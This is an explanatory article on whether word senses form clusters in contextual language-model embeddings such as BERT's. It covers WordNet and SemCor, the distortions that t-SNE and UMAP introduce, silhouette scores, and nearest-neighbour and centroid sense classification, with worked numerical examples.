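# Word senses as clusters in contextual language model embeddings

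## Word senses, and the vector a model gives each occurrence of a word

A word sense is one of the meanings that a word form can have. "Bank" can mean a financial institution or the sloping ground beside a river. A language model is a neural network trained to predict words in text. It represents each occurrence of a word as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that gives the occurrence a position in a space with that many dimensions. The vector depends on the surrounding text, and the vectors for "bank" in its financial sense tend to be closer to one another than to those for its river sense. Researchers use this grouping to label senses in running text, to find senses without a dictionary and to study how models process language. The shape of the grouping is less settled, and the vectors for one sense might form a separate clump, fill one part of a continuous cloud, or differ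 from those for another sense along a single axis.

### Unrelated and related senses

The two meanings of "bank" share only their form, a relation linguists call homonymy. "Newspaper" can mean a firm (the newspaper dismissed its editor) or the object that the firm makes (the newspaper got wet). Linguists call it polysemy when a word's senses are related like this. Haber and Poesio (2024), in *Polysemy*, survey research on both and cite estimates that about 4% of English words have unrelated meanings, while 40% of frequent words, or on some accounts nearly every content word, have related ones.

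The relation between two senses can be a metaphor, as with the mouth of a river, or a shift from one aspect of a thing to another, as when "chicken" means the bird or its meat. Homonymy and polysemy are relations between two senses, so one word can show both. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the sentence "The bank is on the corner of Nassau and Witherspoon", where "bank" means the building. That sense is related to the institution but not to the riverside.

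The border between homonymy and polysemy is vague. Speakers disagree about whether two meanings are related, and a word's history doesn't settle the question because nobody can say how far back to look. The number of senses also depends on the test used. One test combines two uses of a word in a single sentence. "Does Air France serve breakfast and Philadelphia?" sounds odd, which Jurafsky and Martin take as evidence that "serve" has two senses there. Researchers also disagree about whether people store senses as separate entries at all. *Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous* (Trott and Bergen, 2023) proposes a hybrid of the two main views.

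### WordNet and SemCor

To check whether a model separates senses, researchers need a list of senses, called a sense inventory, and text labelled with those senses. The usual inventory is WordNet, a large electronic thesaurus of English. It groups words that can express the same concept into a "synset" and gives each synset a short definition. According to WordNet's *wnstats*, version 3.0 contains 117,659 synsets and 155,287 entries, counting a form once for each part of speech. Only 26,896 of the entries have more than one sense. Among these, verbs average 3.57 senses and nouns 2.79.

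WordNet gives the noun "bass" eight senses in one numbered list, five to do with music and three with fish. Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020) point out in *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge* that WordNet does not mark which senses of a word are related. A test based on WordNet therefore treats confusing the bass singer with the bass voice as being as large an error as confusing the singer with the fish.

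The standard labelled text is SemCor, which consists of 352 texts from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English. According to Sketch Engine's *SemCor*, annotators labelled the texts by hand with WordNet 1.6 senses, and an automatic mapping later converted the labels to version 3.0. Jurafsky and Martin give a count of 226,036 labelled words, though other counts run to about 235,000. In the SemCor sentence "You will find that avocado is unlike other fruit you have ever tasted", for example, "find" is labelled with its ninth verb sense and "fruit" with its first noun sense, the part of a plant rather than a yield or a consequence.

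SemCor's labelled data is spread thinly and unevenly across senses. Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019), in *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, count 33,732 senses in SemCor, about one in six of those in WordNet, with an average of 6.83 occurrences each, though many have only one or two. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, looked for words with at least two senses that each occur at least twice, and only 8,542 of the 33,362 senses in their copy qualified. Nair and colleagues found that for 79.3% of the dictionary words in SemCor, every labelled occurrence has the same sense, although that figure includes words for which the dictionary lists only one sense.

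This unevenness comes from language as much as from SemCor. Sense frequencies, like word frequencies, roughly follow a power law, with a few very high and most low. If the frequency of each sense resembles a random draw from such a distribution, two senses of a word will seldom have similar frequencies, and one will usually be much more common than the rest. Kilgarriff (2004), in *How Dominant is the Commonest Sense of a Word?*, built a mathematical model of this, with parameters taken from word frequencies. In the model, the expected dominance of the most common sense rises with the number of times the word occurs in the corpus. A program that ignores the sentence and always picks the most common sense therefore does rather well. It reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and coverage) of 64.8 out of 100 in the test that Coenen and colleagues used.

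### One vector per word form

Word2vec, an influential system from 2013, computes a single vector for each word form from the words that tend to occur near it. This vector is called a static embedding because it is the same in every sentence. The financial and river uses of "bank" both contribute to its vector, and the more common use contributes more.

Earlier vectors, made of plain counts, had the same problem. Schütze (1998), in *Automatic Word Sense Discrimination*, gives a toy example in which "judge" occurs 300 times near "legal" and 75 times near "clothes", while "robe" has counts of 133 and 200. The vector for "suit" combines its lawsuit and garment uses, so it lies between the two axes. Schütze instead represented each occurrence by the sum of the vectors of the words around it, clustered these sums, and treated each cluster as a sense. At the best settings, about 90% of occurrences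 were assigned the right sense, averaged over ten real words and ten artificial ones made by merging unrelated word pairs. The method did worse on senses with no typical topic, such as "train" meaning to teach. Reisinger and Mooney (2010), in *Multi-Prototype Vector-Space Models of Word Meaning*, then gave each word several vectors, one per cluster of contexts, so that "club" could be close to both "bat" and "association" without making those two words close to each other. With features from Wikipedia, the correlation with one set of human similarity ratings rose from 0.53 with one vector per word to 0.76 with twenty. They did not assume that the clusters were dictionary senses, and one cluster for "position" was not, since it contained reports about hurricanes.

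### One vector per occurrence

A contextual embedding is a vector that a model computes separately for each occurrence of a word. Most of the early work on word senses used BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a starting vector for each token and combines it with information about the token's position in the text. At this stage, every occurrence of "bank" has the same vector, apart from the position information. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in BERT-base and 24 in BERT-large. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information between tokens.

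Attention works as follows. The model multiplies the current vector of each token by three learned matrices, which yields a query q, a key k and a value v. For token i it takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token j, and turns the results into positive weights that sum to one:

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here d is the number of dimensions of a query. The model then sums the values of all tokens using these weights, Σ_j a_ij v_j, multiplies the sum by another learned matrix, and adds the result to the vector of token i. If "bank" gives a high weight to "river" in "we moored by the bank of the river", its vector shifts by an amount that depends mostly on "river". In "the bank raised its interest rates", the shift comes from other words and moves the vector in a different direction. Each layer runs several of these computations in parallel, with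 different matrices, and then passes every token's vector through the layer's own small neural network. The next layer starts from vectors that already contain context, so "bank" can get from "river" some of the information that "river" got from "moored".

An occurrence thus has one vector per layer, and researchers have to choose which layers to use and how to combine them. Wiedemann and colleagues join the vectors from the last four layers end to end, while Nair and colleagues add them. A model may also split a word into pieces, such as "riverbank" into "river" and "bank". Researchers commonly average the vectors of the pieces, as Wiedemann and colleagues do.

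BERT is an encoder, so each token can attend to the words on both sides of it. In a decoder, such as GPT-2 or Llama, every token gives zero attention weight to the tokens after it, because designers train these models to predict the next token and must keep it out of the computation. If two texts begin "The bank was steep" and "The bank was closed", an encoder can give the two occurrences of "bank" different vectors. A decoder gives them the same vector in every layer, because the preceding text is the same, and "steep" and "closed" can affect only the vectors after "bank". A decoder can give "bank" different vectors in "the muddy bank" and "the merchant bank", because the distinguishing word comes before it.

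### Cosine, distance and centroid

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors x and y point the same way:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The value is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Many authors work with the cosine distance, 1 − cos(x, y). Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two points:

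‖x − y‖ = √( Σ_k (x_k − y_k)² )

Schütze's toy counts show how a change in a word's frequency can alter Euclidean distance without altering cosine similarity. The vectors for "judge" (300, 75) and "robe" (133, 200) have a cosine of 0.74 and a Euclidean distance of about 209. If "judge" occurred twice as often in the same contexts, its vector would be (600, 150). The cosine would stay at 0.74, but the distance would grow to about 470.

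The centroid of a sense s is the average of the vectors of its n labelled occurrences:

c_s = (1/n) Σ_i x_i

A new occurrence can then take the sense of the nearest centroid. With two senses and Euclidean distance, this puts a flat boundary halfway between the centroids. Any set of points has a centroid, however scattered the points are, and the centroid may lie where there are no occurrences.

### Clusters, regions and directions

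Authors often use the words for these shapes loosely. Wiedemann and colleagues, for instance, use both "regions" and "clusters" to describe the same plots, but the terms mean different things. A cluster is a dense group of vectors with a sparse gap around it. A region is a part of the space where most vectors belong to one sense, with or without a gap at its edge. A direction is an axis along which a vector's position measures some property. Coenen and colleagues note that grammatical number and tense correspond to directions in word2vec. A few invented points in the plane show the difference, with A and B as the two senses of a word.

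| Picture | Occurrences of A | Occurrences of B | Smallest distance between an A and a B | Largest distance within a sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated clusters | (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) | (8,8), (8,9), (9,8) | 9.2 | 1.4 |
| Adjoining regions | (1,1), (2,1), (3,1), (1,2), (2,2), (3,2) | (4,1), (5,1), (6,1), (4,2), (5,2), (6,2) | 1 | 2.2 |
| Single direction | (1,0), (1,5), (1,10) | (3,0), (3,5), (3,10) | 2 | 10 |

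Anyone could find the two senses in the isolated clusters without the labels. The adjoining regions form an even grid, and a vertical line at 3.5 separates A from B perfectly. But nobody could locate that line without labels, because neighbours across it are exactly as close as neighbours on the same side. In the last row, the sense depends only on the horizontal coordinate, and the vertical one might reflect grammar or topic. Every point's nearest neighbour belongs to the other sense, so a clustering program would probably form three pairs, each with one A and one B.

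The same labelled data can fit more than one of these pictures. The isolated clusters also occupy two regions and differ along a direction, since the two coordinates of each A add up to 2 or 3 and those of each B to 16 or 17. The grid has regions and a direction but no clusters. If the occurrences of B formed a ring around those of A, each sense would have its own region, but no single direction would separate them. The nearest-centroid rule correctly labels every point in all three rows of the table.

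## What plots of a single word's occurrences show

The invented points in the table lie in a plane, where a gap is easy to see. A vector from BERT-base has 768 coordinates, so researchers reduce each vector to two coordinates to show real occurrences in a scatter plot. Much of the early evidence for sense clusters in BERT came from plots like these.

### Context Atlas

Coenen and colleagues built an interactive tool that plots a word's occurrences. The user types a word, and the tool retrieves 1,000 sentences containing it from the introductions to English Wikipedia articles. (Text from elsewhere in the articles was often fragmentary.) BERT-base processes each sentence, and the tool extracts the word's vector from the layer the user chose. It then plots the 1,000 vectors in two dimensions using a method called UMAP.

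The points in the plot for "die" form three well-separated groups, which the authors identify with three meanings of the word. Within one group, the sentences are roughly ordered by how many people died. The authors report that different senses of a word typically occupy different places in these plots, but they judged this by inspection and present the work as exploratory.

The Wikipedia sentences have no sense labels, so users have to read them to find out what a group has in common. To help with this, the public version of the tool, Context Atlas, prints a word on the plot wherever many sentences containing that word lie close together, as Coenen, Reif and colleagues explain in *Language, Context, and Geometry in Neural Networks*. For "class", one group concerns the working, middle and upper classes, another concerns schools, and others concern class-action lawsuits and equivalence classes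 in mathematics.

The points for "walk" divide into nouns ("take a walk") and verbs ("they walk"). The noun and the verb mean nearly the same thing, so grammar may explain this division better than sense does. A word's position in the sentence can also shape a plot. With vectors from the first layer, the occurrences of "happy" form a spiral, in which sentences with "happy" as the third word lie between those with it second and those with it fourth.

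### "Bank" in three models

Wiedemann and colleagues plotted occurrences that already had sense labels and coloured each point by its sense. They took occurrences of "bank" from the training data of Senseval-3, a sense-labelling competition, and excluded senses that occurred only once, leaving six. They computed vectors for the same sentences with three models and reduced them to two dimensions with t-SNE.

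The three models, Flair, ELMo and BERT-large, use context differently. Flair joins a static vector for the word to the outputs of two networks that process the text character by character, one from left to right and the other from right to left. ELMo also has a network for each direction, but its networks process whole words, and it sums the outputs of its layers.

In the Flair plot, most senses are scattered across the picture. In the ELMo plot, the main senses tend to occupy different parts of a single cloud. Only BERT's plot has clearly separate clusters, and only for some senses. Other senses occupy mostly separate, adjoining regions of a larger cluster. BERT's vectors also gave the best results of the three when used to label senses, so the difference between the models is probably real. The plots cover only one word, though, and a t-SNE plot can change with its settings.

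### How t-SNE and UMAP place the points

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the calculation behind t-SNE. For each vector x_i, it turns the distances to all other vectors into weights that sum to one:

p_j|i = exp(−‖x_j − x_i‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k≠i exp(−‖x_k − x_i‖² / 2σ_i²)

The weight is large for near neighbours and almost zero for distant vectors. The program chooses the width σ_i separately for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. This number is a setting called the perplexity, typically between 5 and 50. The program then averages the weights for the two directions of each pair and rescales them to give p_ij.

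The plot has weights of its own. For two plotted points y_i and y_j, the weight q_ij is proportional to 1 / (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²). The program moves the points around, step by step, to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of weights:

Σ_ij p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

Near neighbours have a large p_ij, so placing them far apart adds a lot to the sum. Distant pairs have a p_ij close to zero and add little, whatever the exact distance. The plot therefore keeps neighbours together but does not keep distances to scale.

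The two weight formulas also widen gaps. With σ_i = 1 and without the sums that normalise the weights, two vectors at distance 1 have a weight of 0.61, which the plot reproduces at a distance of 0.8. Two vectors at distance 3 have a weight of 0.011, which the plot reproduces at a distance of about 9.4. The ratio between the two distances therefore grows from 3 in the original space to nearly 12 in the plot.

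Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, tested t-SNE on artificial data of known shape. When one group was ten times as spread out as another, the plot showed them at about the same size, because σ_i adapts to the local density. When they drew 500 points at random from a single round cloud in 100 dimensions, a perplexity of 2 produced what looked like dramatic clusters, while a perplexity of 30 spread the points fairly evenly.

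UMAP works in a similar way. Coenen and Pearce explain in *Understanding UMAP* that it draws a radius around each vector, based on the distance to its nth nearest neighbour, and links vectors whose radii overlap. The links weaken as the radius grows, but every vector stays linked to at least its closest neighbour. UMAP then arranges points in the plane so that their links match the original ones as closely as possible. The radius is short where vectors are crowded and long where they are sparse, so the sizes of the plotted groups mean little. A low n can produce spurious clusters.

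Coenen and Pearce think the distances between clusters in a UMAP plot are likely to be meaningless. UMAP's developers, however, say in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that meaningful distances are one of the method's goals. They add that clusters can end up with a fair amount of space between them as a result. On his personal blog, Bashir quotes a warning from UMAP's documentation that the method can create false tears in clusters.

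### The silhouette score

The silhouette score is a common measure of how well a set of points divides into given groups. For one point, a is the average distance to the other members of its own group, and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The point's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is 0.75 if a is 2 and b is 8, and 0.2 if a is 4 and b is 5. The average over all points lies between −1 and 1, and it is higher when the groups are further apart relative to their width.

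When the invented points in the earlier table are grouped by sense, the average score is 0.89 for the isolated clusters, 0.51 for the adjoining regions and −0.20 for the single direction. So an even grid with no gap between senses can score about 0.5, and senses that a straight line separates can score below zero.

Bergam and colleagues used this score to prove that the strength of the clusters in a t-SNE plot can be badly misleading. Their argument starts from the formula for p_j|i, where adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(−C / 2σ_i²). This factor cancels, so the weights stay the same, and so do the plots that t-SNE can produce.

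Suppose that all distances are 1 within two groups and 3 between them, which gives a silhouette score of 0.67. Adding 100 to the squared distances turns 1 into 10.05 and 3 into 10.44. The score drops to 0.04, yet the t-SNE plot can be identical. The proof shows that for any clustered set of vectors, there is another set with the same t-SNE plots at every perplexity, whose silhouette score is as small a fraction of the original as one likes. When such a set was built for real measurements of 2,638 cells, its plot was almost indistinguishable from the original.

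This matters for word vectors because each occurrence comes from its own sentence. If part of every vector reflected details specific to its sentence, and these parts were equally long and at right angles to one another, they would add the same amount to every squared distance. Real vectors could fit this description only roughly, but to the extent that they do, a t-SNE plot hides the sentence-specific part and makes the remaining differences look larger than they are.

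The impostor keeps the order of the distances, however, so each vector has the same nearest neighbours as in the original. A plot with labelled points, like the one for "bank", is therefore reasonable evidence that near neighbours tend to share a sense, but weak evidence about whether there is a gap or how wide it is. A plot without gaps is not conclusive either. When Bergam and colleagues added one point at the overall average of two clearly separated high-dimensional groups, the clusters disappeared from the plot.

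### "Run" under two projections

Principal component analysis (PCA) distorts less. It finds the axes along which the vectors vary most, and a plot uses the first two. This kind of projection can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it, so a gap in a PCA plot also exists in the full space. But two axes leave out a great deal of the variance. Yenicelik, Schmidt and Kilcher (2020), in *How does BERT capture semantics?*, found that ten axes captured only 30% of it for the words "was", "one" and "is".

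They plotted BERT's last-layer vectors for "run" with both PCA and UMAP, with nouns in red and verbs in blue. They cite the PCA plot as one of numerous counterexamples to the idea that BERT clearly distinguishes between meanings. The two plots alone can't establish whether it does, because a gap that appears only under UMAP may lie in dimensions that PCA left out, or UMAP may have produced it. The colours also mark part of speech, so even a clean split could reflect grammar rather than sense. Yenicelik and colleagues objected that the earlier evidence for clusters was only qualitative. They then ran clustering algorithms, and the resulting groups only partly matched the WordNet senses.

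### Four dictionary words

Tóth and Abdelzaher compared groups before and after projection in *Probing visualizations of neural word embeddings for lexicographic use*, presented at the eLex lexicography conference in 2023. For each of the words "full", "mouth", "risk" and "sound", they combined the example sentences in the online Oxford Learner's Dictionaries with 1,000 sentences from the British National Corpus, and took the word's 1,024-dimensional vector from the last layer of BERT-large.

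They then grouped the vectors with k-means, which starts with k centroids, assigns every vector to the nearest one, recalculates the centroids and repeats. They tried every k from 2 to 15 and took the one with the highest silhouette score as the suggested number of groups. They did this in the full space and again after each of four projection methods, including t-SNE.

| Word | Oxford senses | Groups in 1,024 dimensions | Silhouette score | Groups after t-SNE | Silhouette score |
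|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| full | 11 | 3 | 0.113 | 2 | 0.563 |
| mouth | 5 | 2 | 0.112 | 3 | 0.481 |
| risk | 6 | 5 | 0.106 | 10 | 0.487 |
| sound | 9 | 4 | 0.107 | 4 | 0.591 |

Scores in the full space were all low, and each of the four projection methods raised them. The suggested number of groups was smaller than the number of dictionary senses in every case except "risk" after t-SNE, which had ten groups for six senses.

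Many of the groups followed grammar or genre. In the full embedding space, one of the two groups for "mouth" consisted mostly of sentences from romantic fiction, and the other contained all the dictionary examples, whatever their sense. A projection called spectral embedding split "full" largely by whether a noun followed directly or the word appeared in a phrase such as "was full of", so "full of books" and "full of pain" were in the same group. Some groups did match senses. In the t-SNE plot for "sound", the sense meaning a passage of water formed a separate cluster from the senses to do with phonetics, music and television. Setting the number of groups to the number of dictionary senses didn't help. With five groups for "mouth", the mouth of a river shared a group with uses about speaking.

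Tóth and Abdelzaher regard the higher scores after projection as an improvement, and they recommend the plots to lexicographers as a way to find patterns of use and example sentences. They also found the groups for "risk" more coherent after t-SNE, with separate groups for "at risk", health and finance. This gives their view some support, although ten groups are likely to be more uniform than five anyway. The higher scores are poor evidence of gaps between senses, because the t-SNE values are close to the 0.51 of the even grid, and t-SNE can raise the score without changing which vectors are neighbours. Also, when they changed how spectral embedding measures similarity, the score for "mouth" rose from 0.577 to 0.775, even though its groups mixed different uses more than before.

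The low scores in 1,024 dimensions don't show that the senses are mixed together, either. K-means formed its groups without sense labels, so the scores apply to divisions such as romantic fiction versus everything else. Details specific to each sentence would also lower the scores, even if every occurrence had the same sense as its nearest neighbours. Labelled occurrences and measurements in the full space are needed to find out whether a gap separates two senses.

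## Classifying senses by nearest neighbour

Researchers can use labelled occurrences to run a simple test in the full embedding space. If occurrences of a word in the same sense lie near one another, the label of a nearby occurrence should be a good guess at the sense of a new one, and researchers can count how often the guess is right. Choosing an occurrence's sense from a sense inventory is called word sense disambiguation.

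### The nearest occurrence or the nearest centroid

A program uses the model to compute a vector for every labelled occurrence of a word in a corpus such as SemCor, and stores each vector with its sense. To classify a new occurrence of "bank", the program computes its vector in the same way and compares it only with the stored vectors for "bank".

In k-nearest-neighbour classification (k-NN), the program finds the k stored vectors closest to the new one and picks the sense that most of them have. If k is 1, it copies the label of the closest vector. In centroid classification, the program averages the stored vectors for each sense beforehand and picks the sense with the closest centroid:

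ŝ = argmin_s ‖x − c_s‖

Here x is the vector of the new occurrence, c_s is the centroid of sense s, and argmin_s means the sense with the smallest distance. Both methods can use cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance.

Suppose that "bank" has four labelled occurrences in a plane, and that a new occurrence lies at (4, 3).

| Labelled occurrence | Sense | Squared distance from (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
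| (5, 2) | money | 2 |
| (4, 1) | money | 4 |
| (2, 5) | river | 8 |
| (1, 4) | river | 10 |

The closest occurrence has the money sense, so k-NN with k = 1 picks money. With k = 3, money wins by two votes to one. For the other method, the centroids are (4.5, 1.5) for money and (1.5, 4.5) for river. The squared distances are

(4 − 4.5)² + (3 − 1.5)² = 2.5 for money

(4 − 1.5)² + (3 − 4.5)² = 8.5 for river

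so the money sense wins again.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose there were one more labelled occurrence with the river sense at (4, 4), perhaps because its sentence also mentions a loan. Its squared distance from the new occurrence would be only 1, so k-NN with k = 1 would now pick river. The river centroid would move to about (2.3, 4.3), a squared distance of 4.6 from the new occurrence, and centroid classification would still pick money. Averaging makes the result less sensitive to one odd sentence, but a sense whose occurrences lie in two separate places gets a single centroid, which may fall between them.

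A large k causes trouble when one sense is much more common than another. If "bank" has 20 stored occurrences with the money sense and two with the river sense, at least three of any five neighbours have the money sense, and river can never win with k = 5. Wiedemann and colleagues therefore cap k at the number of labelled occurrences of the word's rarest sense:

k' = min(k, |V_s|)

Here V_s is the set of stored vectors for the rarest sense, so k' is 2 in this example. Centroid classification doesn't have this problem, since every sense has one centroid however common it is.

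Both methods need at least one labelled occurrence of the word. If there is none, programs usually choose the word's most frequent sense. The most-frequent-sense baseline does this for every word, so these fallback answers are not evidence about the vectors. The vector also makes no difference if all the stored occurrences of a word have the same sense, as they do for most words in SemCor. Neither method can pick a sense that has no labelled occurrence, however well the model separates that sense from the others.

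### From context2vec to BERT

The centroid method, which represents each sense by the average of its labelled vectors, is older than BERT. Melamud, Goldberger and Dagan used it in 2016 with context2vec, a recurrent network that computes a vector from the words around the target, and Peters and colleagues used it in 2018 with ELMo. According to *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues, 2021), the two groups arrived at the method independently. Their classifiers rivalled systems trained specifically for disambiguation.

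Coenen and colleagues repeated the ELMo experiment with BERT-base. They computed centroids from SemCor and fell back on the most frequent sense for words that it lacks. Their test was a standard suite that combines five competitions, with 7,253 labelled occurrences in all. The classifier reached an F1 score of 71.1, compared with 70.1 for ELMo and 64.8 for the most-frequent-sense baseline. (When a program answers every item, F1 equals the percentage of correct answers.)

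This gain is modest, as BERT's centroids recover 6.3 of the 35.2 points the baseline misses, or about 18%. The one-point lead over ELMo is weak evidence that BERT's vectors separate senses better, but Loureiro and colleagues found a larger lead on the same suite. They give the following scores for centroids from SemCor, first for all words together and then by part of speech.

| Source of the vectors | All words | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives | Adverbs |
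|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-frequent-sense baseline | 64.8 | 67.6 | 49.6 | 73.1 | 80.5 |
| context2vec | 69.0 | 71.0 | 57.6 | 75.2 | 82.7 |
| ELMo | 69.0 | 70.9 | 57.3 | 77.4 | 82.4 |
| BERT-base | 72.2 | 74.0 | 61.7 | 77.7 | 85.8 |
| BERT-large | 73.5 | 75.1 | 63.2 | 79.5 | 85.3 |

BERT-base scores 3.2 points higher than ELMo here. Loureiro and colleagues summed the vectors from BERT's last four layers, which may explain why they report a higher BERT-base score than Coenen and colleagues do, but it can't explain why their ELMo score is lower.

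Verbs have the lowest scores. WordNet divides them finely, listing 41 senses for the verb "run", 12 of which denote some kind of motion. But verbs also show the largest gain over the baseline, 13.6 points for BERT-large compared with 7.5 for nouns, so their low scores don't show that their vectors carry little information about sense.

Coenen and colleagues described their score of 71.1 as higher than the state of the art, but a system that Vial, Lecouteux and Schwab published the same year reached 79.0. That system trained additional network layers on BERT's vectors and used WordNet's hierarchy to merge sense labels, so it used more information than the distances between vectors.

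### Lexical samples and all-words tests

Wiedemann and colleagues tested k-NN on two kinds of task. The lexical sample tasks, from Senseval-2 and Senseval-3, cover a limited set of words chosen by the organisers, with labelled training sentences for each. The two all-words tasks, from SemEval-2007, require programs to label the words in running text and come with no training data of their own. One uses WordNet's senses, and the other counts similar senses as the same.

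They used BERT-large, joined the outputs of its last four layers to get 4,096 coordinates per occurrence, and measured cosine distance. The scores below are for k = 1, and the all-words scores use labelled occurrences from SemCor.

| Method | Senseval-2 | Senseval-3 | SemEval-2007, coarse senses | SemEval-2007, fine senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-frequent-sense baseline | 54.79 | 58.95 | 70.94 | 48.44 |
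| Flair | 65.27 | 68.75 | 69.24 | 45.92 |
| ELMo | 67.57 | 70.70 | 70.80 | 52.61 |
| BERT-large | 76.10 | 78.62 | 73.61 | 59.82 |
| BERT-large, same part of speech only | 76.10 | 78.62 | 79.30 | 61.38 |
| Best other system cited | 66.90 | 73.40 | 90.60 | 71.40 |

On both lexical samples, nearest-neighbour classification with BERT beat the best earlier systems and made just over half as many errors as the baseline. On the coarse all-words test, BERT scored less than three points above the baseline, Flair and ELMo scored below it, and the best other system scored 17 points higher than BERT. Raising k helped only a little, with best scores of 76.52 on Senseval-2 and 80.12 on Senseval-3 (at k = 10). The cap k' leaves little room for larger gains, because it averages 2.75 for Senseval-2 and 7.63 for Senseval-3.

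Wiedemann and colleagues attribute the weak all-words results mainly to a shortage of labelled examples. The training data for Senseval-2 averages 11.16 examples per sense and that for Senseval-3 averages 32.56, while SemCor averages only 6.83. Senseval-3 has five senses per word and Senseval-2 has two and a half, yet BERT scores higher on Senseval-3. They argue that when a sense has few examples, the nearest neighbour is more likely to resemble the new sentence in some respect other than sense.

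The two kinds of test differ in more than the number of examples. The training sentences of a lexical sample were published together with its test sentences. SemCor differs in content and style from the texts in the all-words tests, as Wiedemann and colleagues also mention, and it has no examples of most WordNet senses.

Part of the gap arose because the first version of the classifier let nouns and verbs with the same dictionary form compete, so a verb could receive a noun's sense. When Wiedemann and colleagues restricted the neighbours to the same part of speech, the coarse score rose from 73.61 to 79.30. When they used labelled WordNet definitions in place of SemCor, the restriction raised the coarse score from 81.11 to 85.23 and the fine score from 55.16 to 61.98. The lexical-sample scores stayed the same because each word in those tests has only one part of speech.

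### What the nearest neighbours have in common

With a k-NN classifier, researchers can look up the sentence that led to each answer. Wiedemann and colleagues print some sentences alongside their nearest neighbours. In some correct pairs, the two sentences share other words besides "bank", as when they describe the banks of two different rivers. Other correct pairs share only the meaning of "bank". For example, a "little earthy bank" by the sea is paired with a bank of snow swept up by the wind, and both are labelled as a long ridge or pile.

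Shared context can also mislead the classifier. In one sentence of a mismatched pair, a marine tells someone to get down behind a grass bank and then throws a grenade into the river. In the other, guns stand all along a river bank. The grass bank is labelled as a long ridge and the river bank as sloping land. The authors think the military setting brought the two vectors together, since other training sentences about grass banks would have given the right answer. They add that the two senses are so similar that speakers might use them interchangeably here.

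Several other errors involve closely related senses. The classifier confused the institution and building senses of "bank" in two sentences about depositing money. It also confused two verb senses of "watch", "to look attentively" and "to follow with the eyes".

One apparent classifier error is probably a labelling mistake. The classifier matched two sentences about property companies that both mention a "land bank", meaning a stock of land for future building. The match looks right, but it counted as wrong because "bank" is labelled as a supply or stock in one sentence and as a financial institution in the other.

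### LMMS and senses without examples

In 2019, Loureiro and Jorge introduced LMMS, a method that handles senses missing from the labelled data. It starts with BERT centroids from SemCor. For a sense without labelled occurrences, it derives a vector from related senses by following WordNet's links between concepts. If SemCor had no example of "bank" meaning a long ridge, for instance, the vector for that sense could come from labelled occurrences of related words such as "ridge". Every sense in WordNet then has a vector to compare against, so the program no longer has to fall back on the most frequent sense.

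A second version of LMMS adds information from each sense's dictionary definition, which raises the number of coordinates from 1,024 to 2,048. In the comparison by Loureiro and colleagues, the first version scores 73.8 on the five-competition suite, the second scores 75.4, and plain BERT-large centroids with the fallback score 73.5.

Following WordNet's links thus added very little to the overall score, and definitions added more. One reason may be that the fallback, the most frequent sense, is often right anyway. A small change in the overall score can therefore hide a larger one for rare senses. The second version scored 2.9 points higher than plain centroids for nouns but 1.8 points lower for adverbs.

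A vector built this way estimates where a sense's occurrences would lie. The improvement shows that the estimate is often good enough to pick the right sense, so related senses of different words must lie near one another to some extent. It doesn't show that the occurrences of an unlabelled sense form a group of their own.

### Twenty nouns from Wikipedia

Loureiro and colleagues built a test called CoarseWSD-20 to see how well the classifier could do when it had plenty of examples and the senses were easy for people to tell apart. The test covers 20 ambiguous nouns, including "apple", "bank", "crane" and "java", with two to five senses each. The labels come from Wikipedia's links. When an editor links "crane" to the article on the bird, for example, that use of the word is labelled with the bird sense. On average, each word has 1,160 training sentences and 510 test sentences.

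People find the task easy. Four annotators labelled 50 test sentences for each word, and their accuracy was at least 96% for every word except "bass" (90%) and "club" (86%). A few sentences are ambiguous even to people. In one, a producer discovers a singer "in a club", which could mean a nightclub or an association.

Averaged over the 20 words, centroid classification was right 95.8% of the time with BERT-large and 94.0% with BERT-base, compared with 66.5% for the baseline. With BERT-large, it made almost nine-tenths fewer errors than the baseline. Loureiro and colleagues call centroid classification "1NN" because it is k-NN with k = 1, applied to the centroids.

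Much of this success depends on topic words. A simpler classifier that averages static vectors for the words in the sentence, ignoring their order, was still right 93.8% of the time, so the vocabulary alone is enough to identify the sense in most of these sentences.

The difference is clearer for rare senses, but accuracy can hide most of it when one sense is much more common than the others. For "deck", the test has 92 sentences about ships and seven about buildings. A program that always answers "ship" is right 92.9% of the time, compared with 91.9% for BERT-large's centroids. But the published scores imply that the centroids identified all seven building uses and mislabelled eight ship uses, while the classifier with static vectors identified only one building use.

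Loureiro and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT-large separately for each word, training the whole model further on the labelled sentences. Accuracy rose to 97.5%. On a second measure, which gives each sense equal weight, the centroids scored higher, with 96.4 against 95.1. They call this measure macro-F1, which penalises false alarms as well as misses. For "deck", "bank", "pound" and "yard", however, the figures for the centroids match average recall, the share of each sense's occurrences that the classifier finds, averaged across senses. The eight false alarms for "deck" barely lower average recall, but they bring macro-F1 down to about 80, well below the reported 95.7. The comparison on the second measure may therefore be unfair to the fine-tuned model, and accuracy is the safer guide.

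### How many examples are enough

When Loureiro and colleagues kept only 1% of the training sentences, the accuracy of the centroids fell from 95.8% to 95.5%, while that of the fine-tuned model fell from 97.5% to 89.0%. In another experiment, they used the same number of examples for every sense and varied that number from one to 30. Three per sense were enough for competitive results, and more brought only small improvements.

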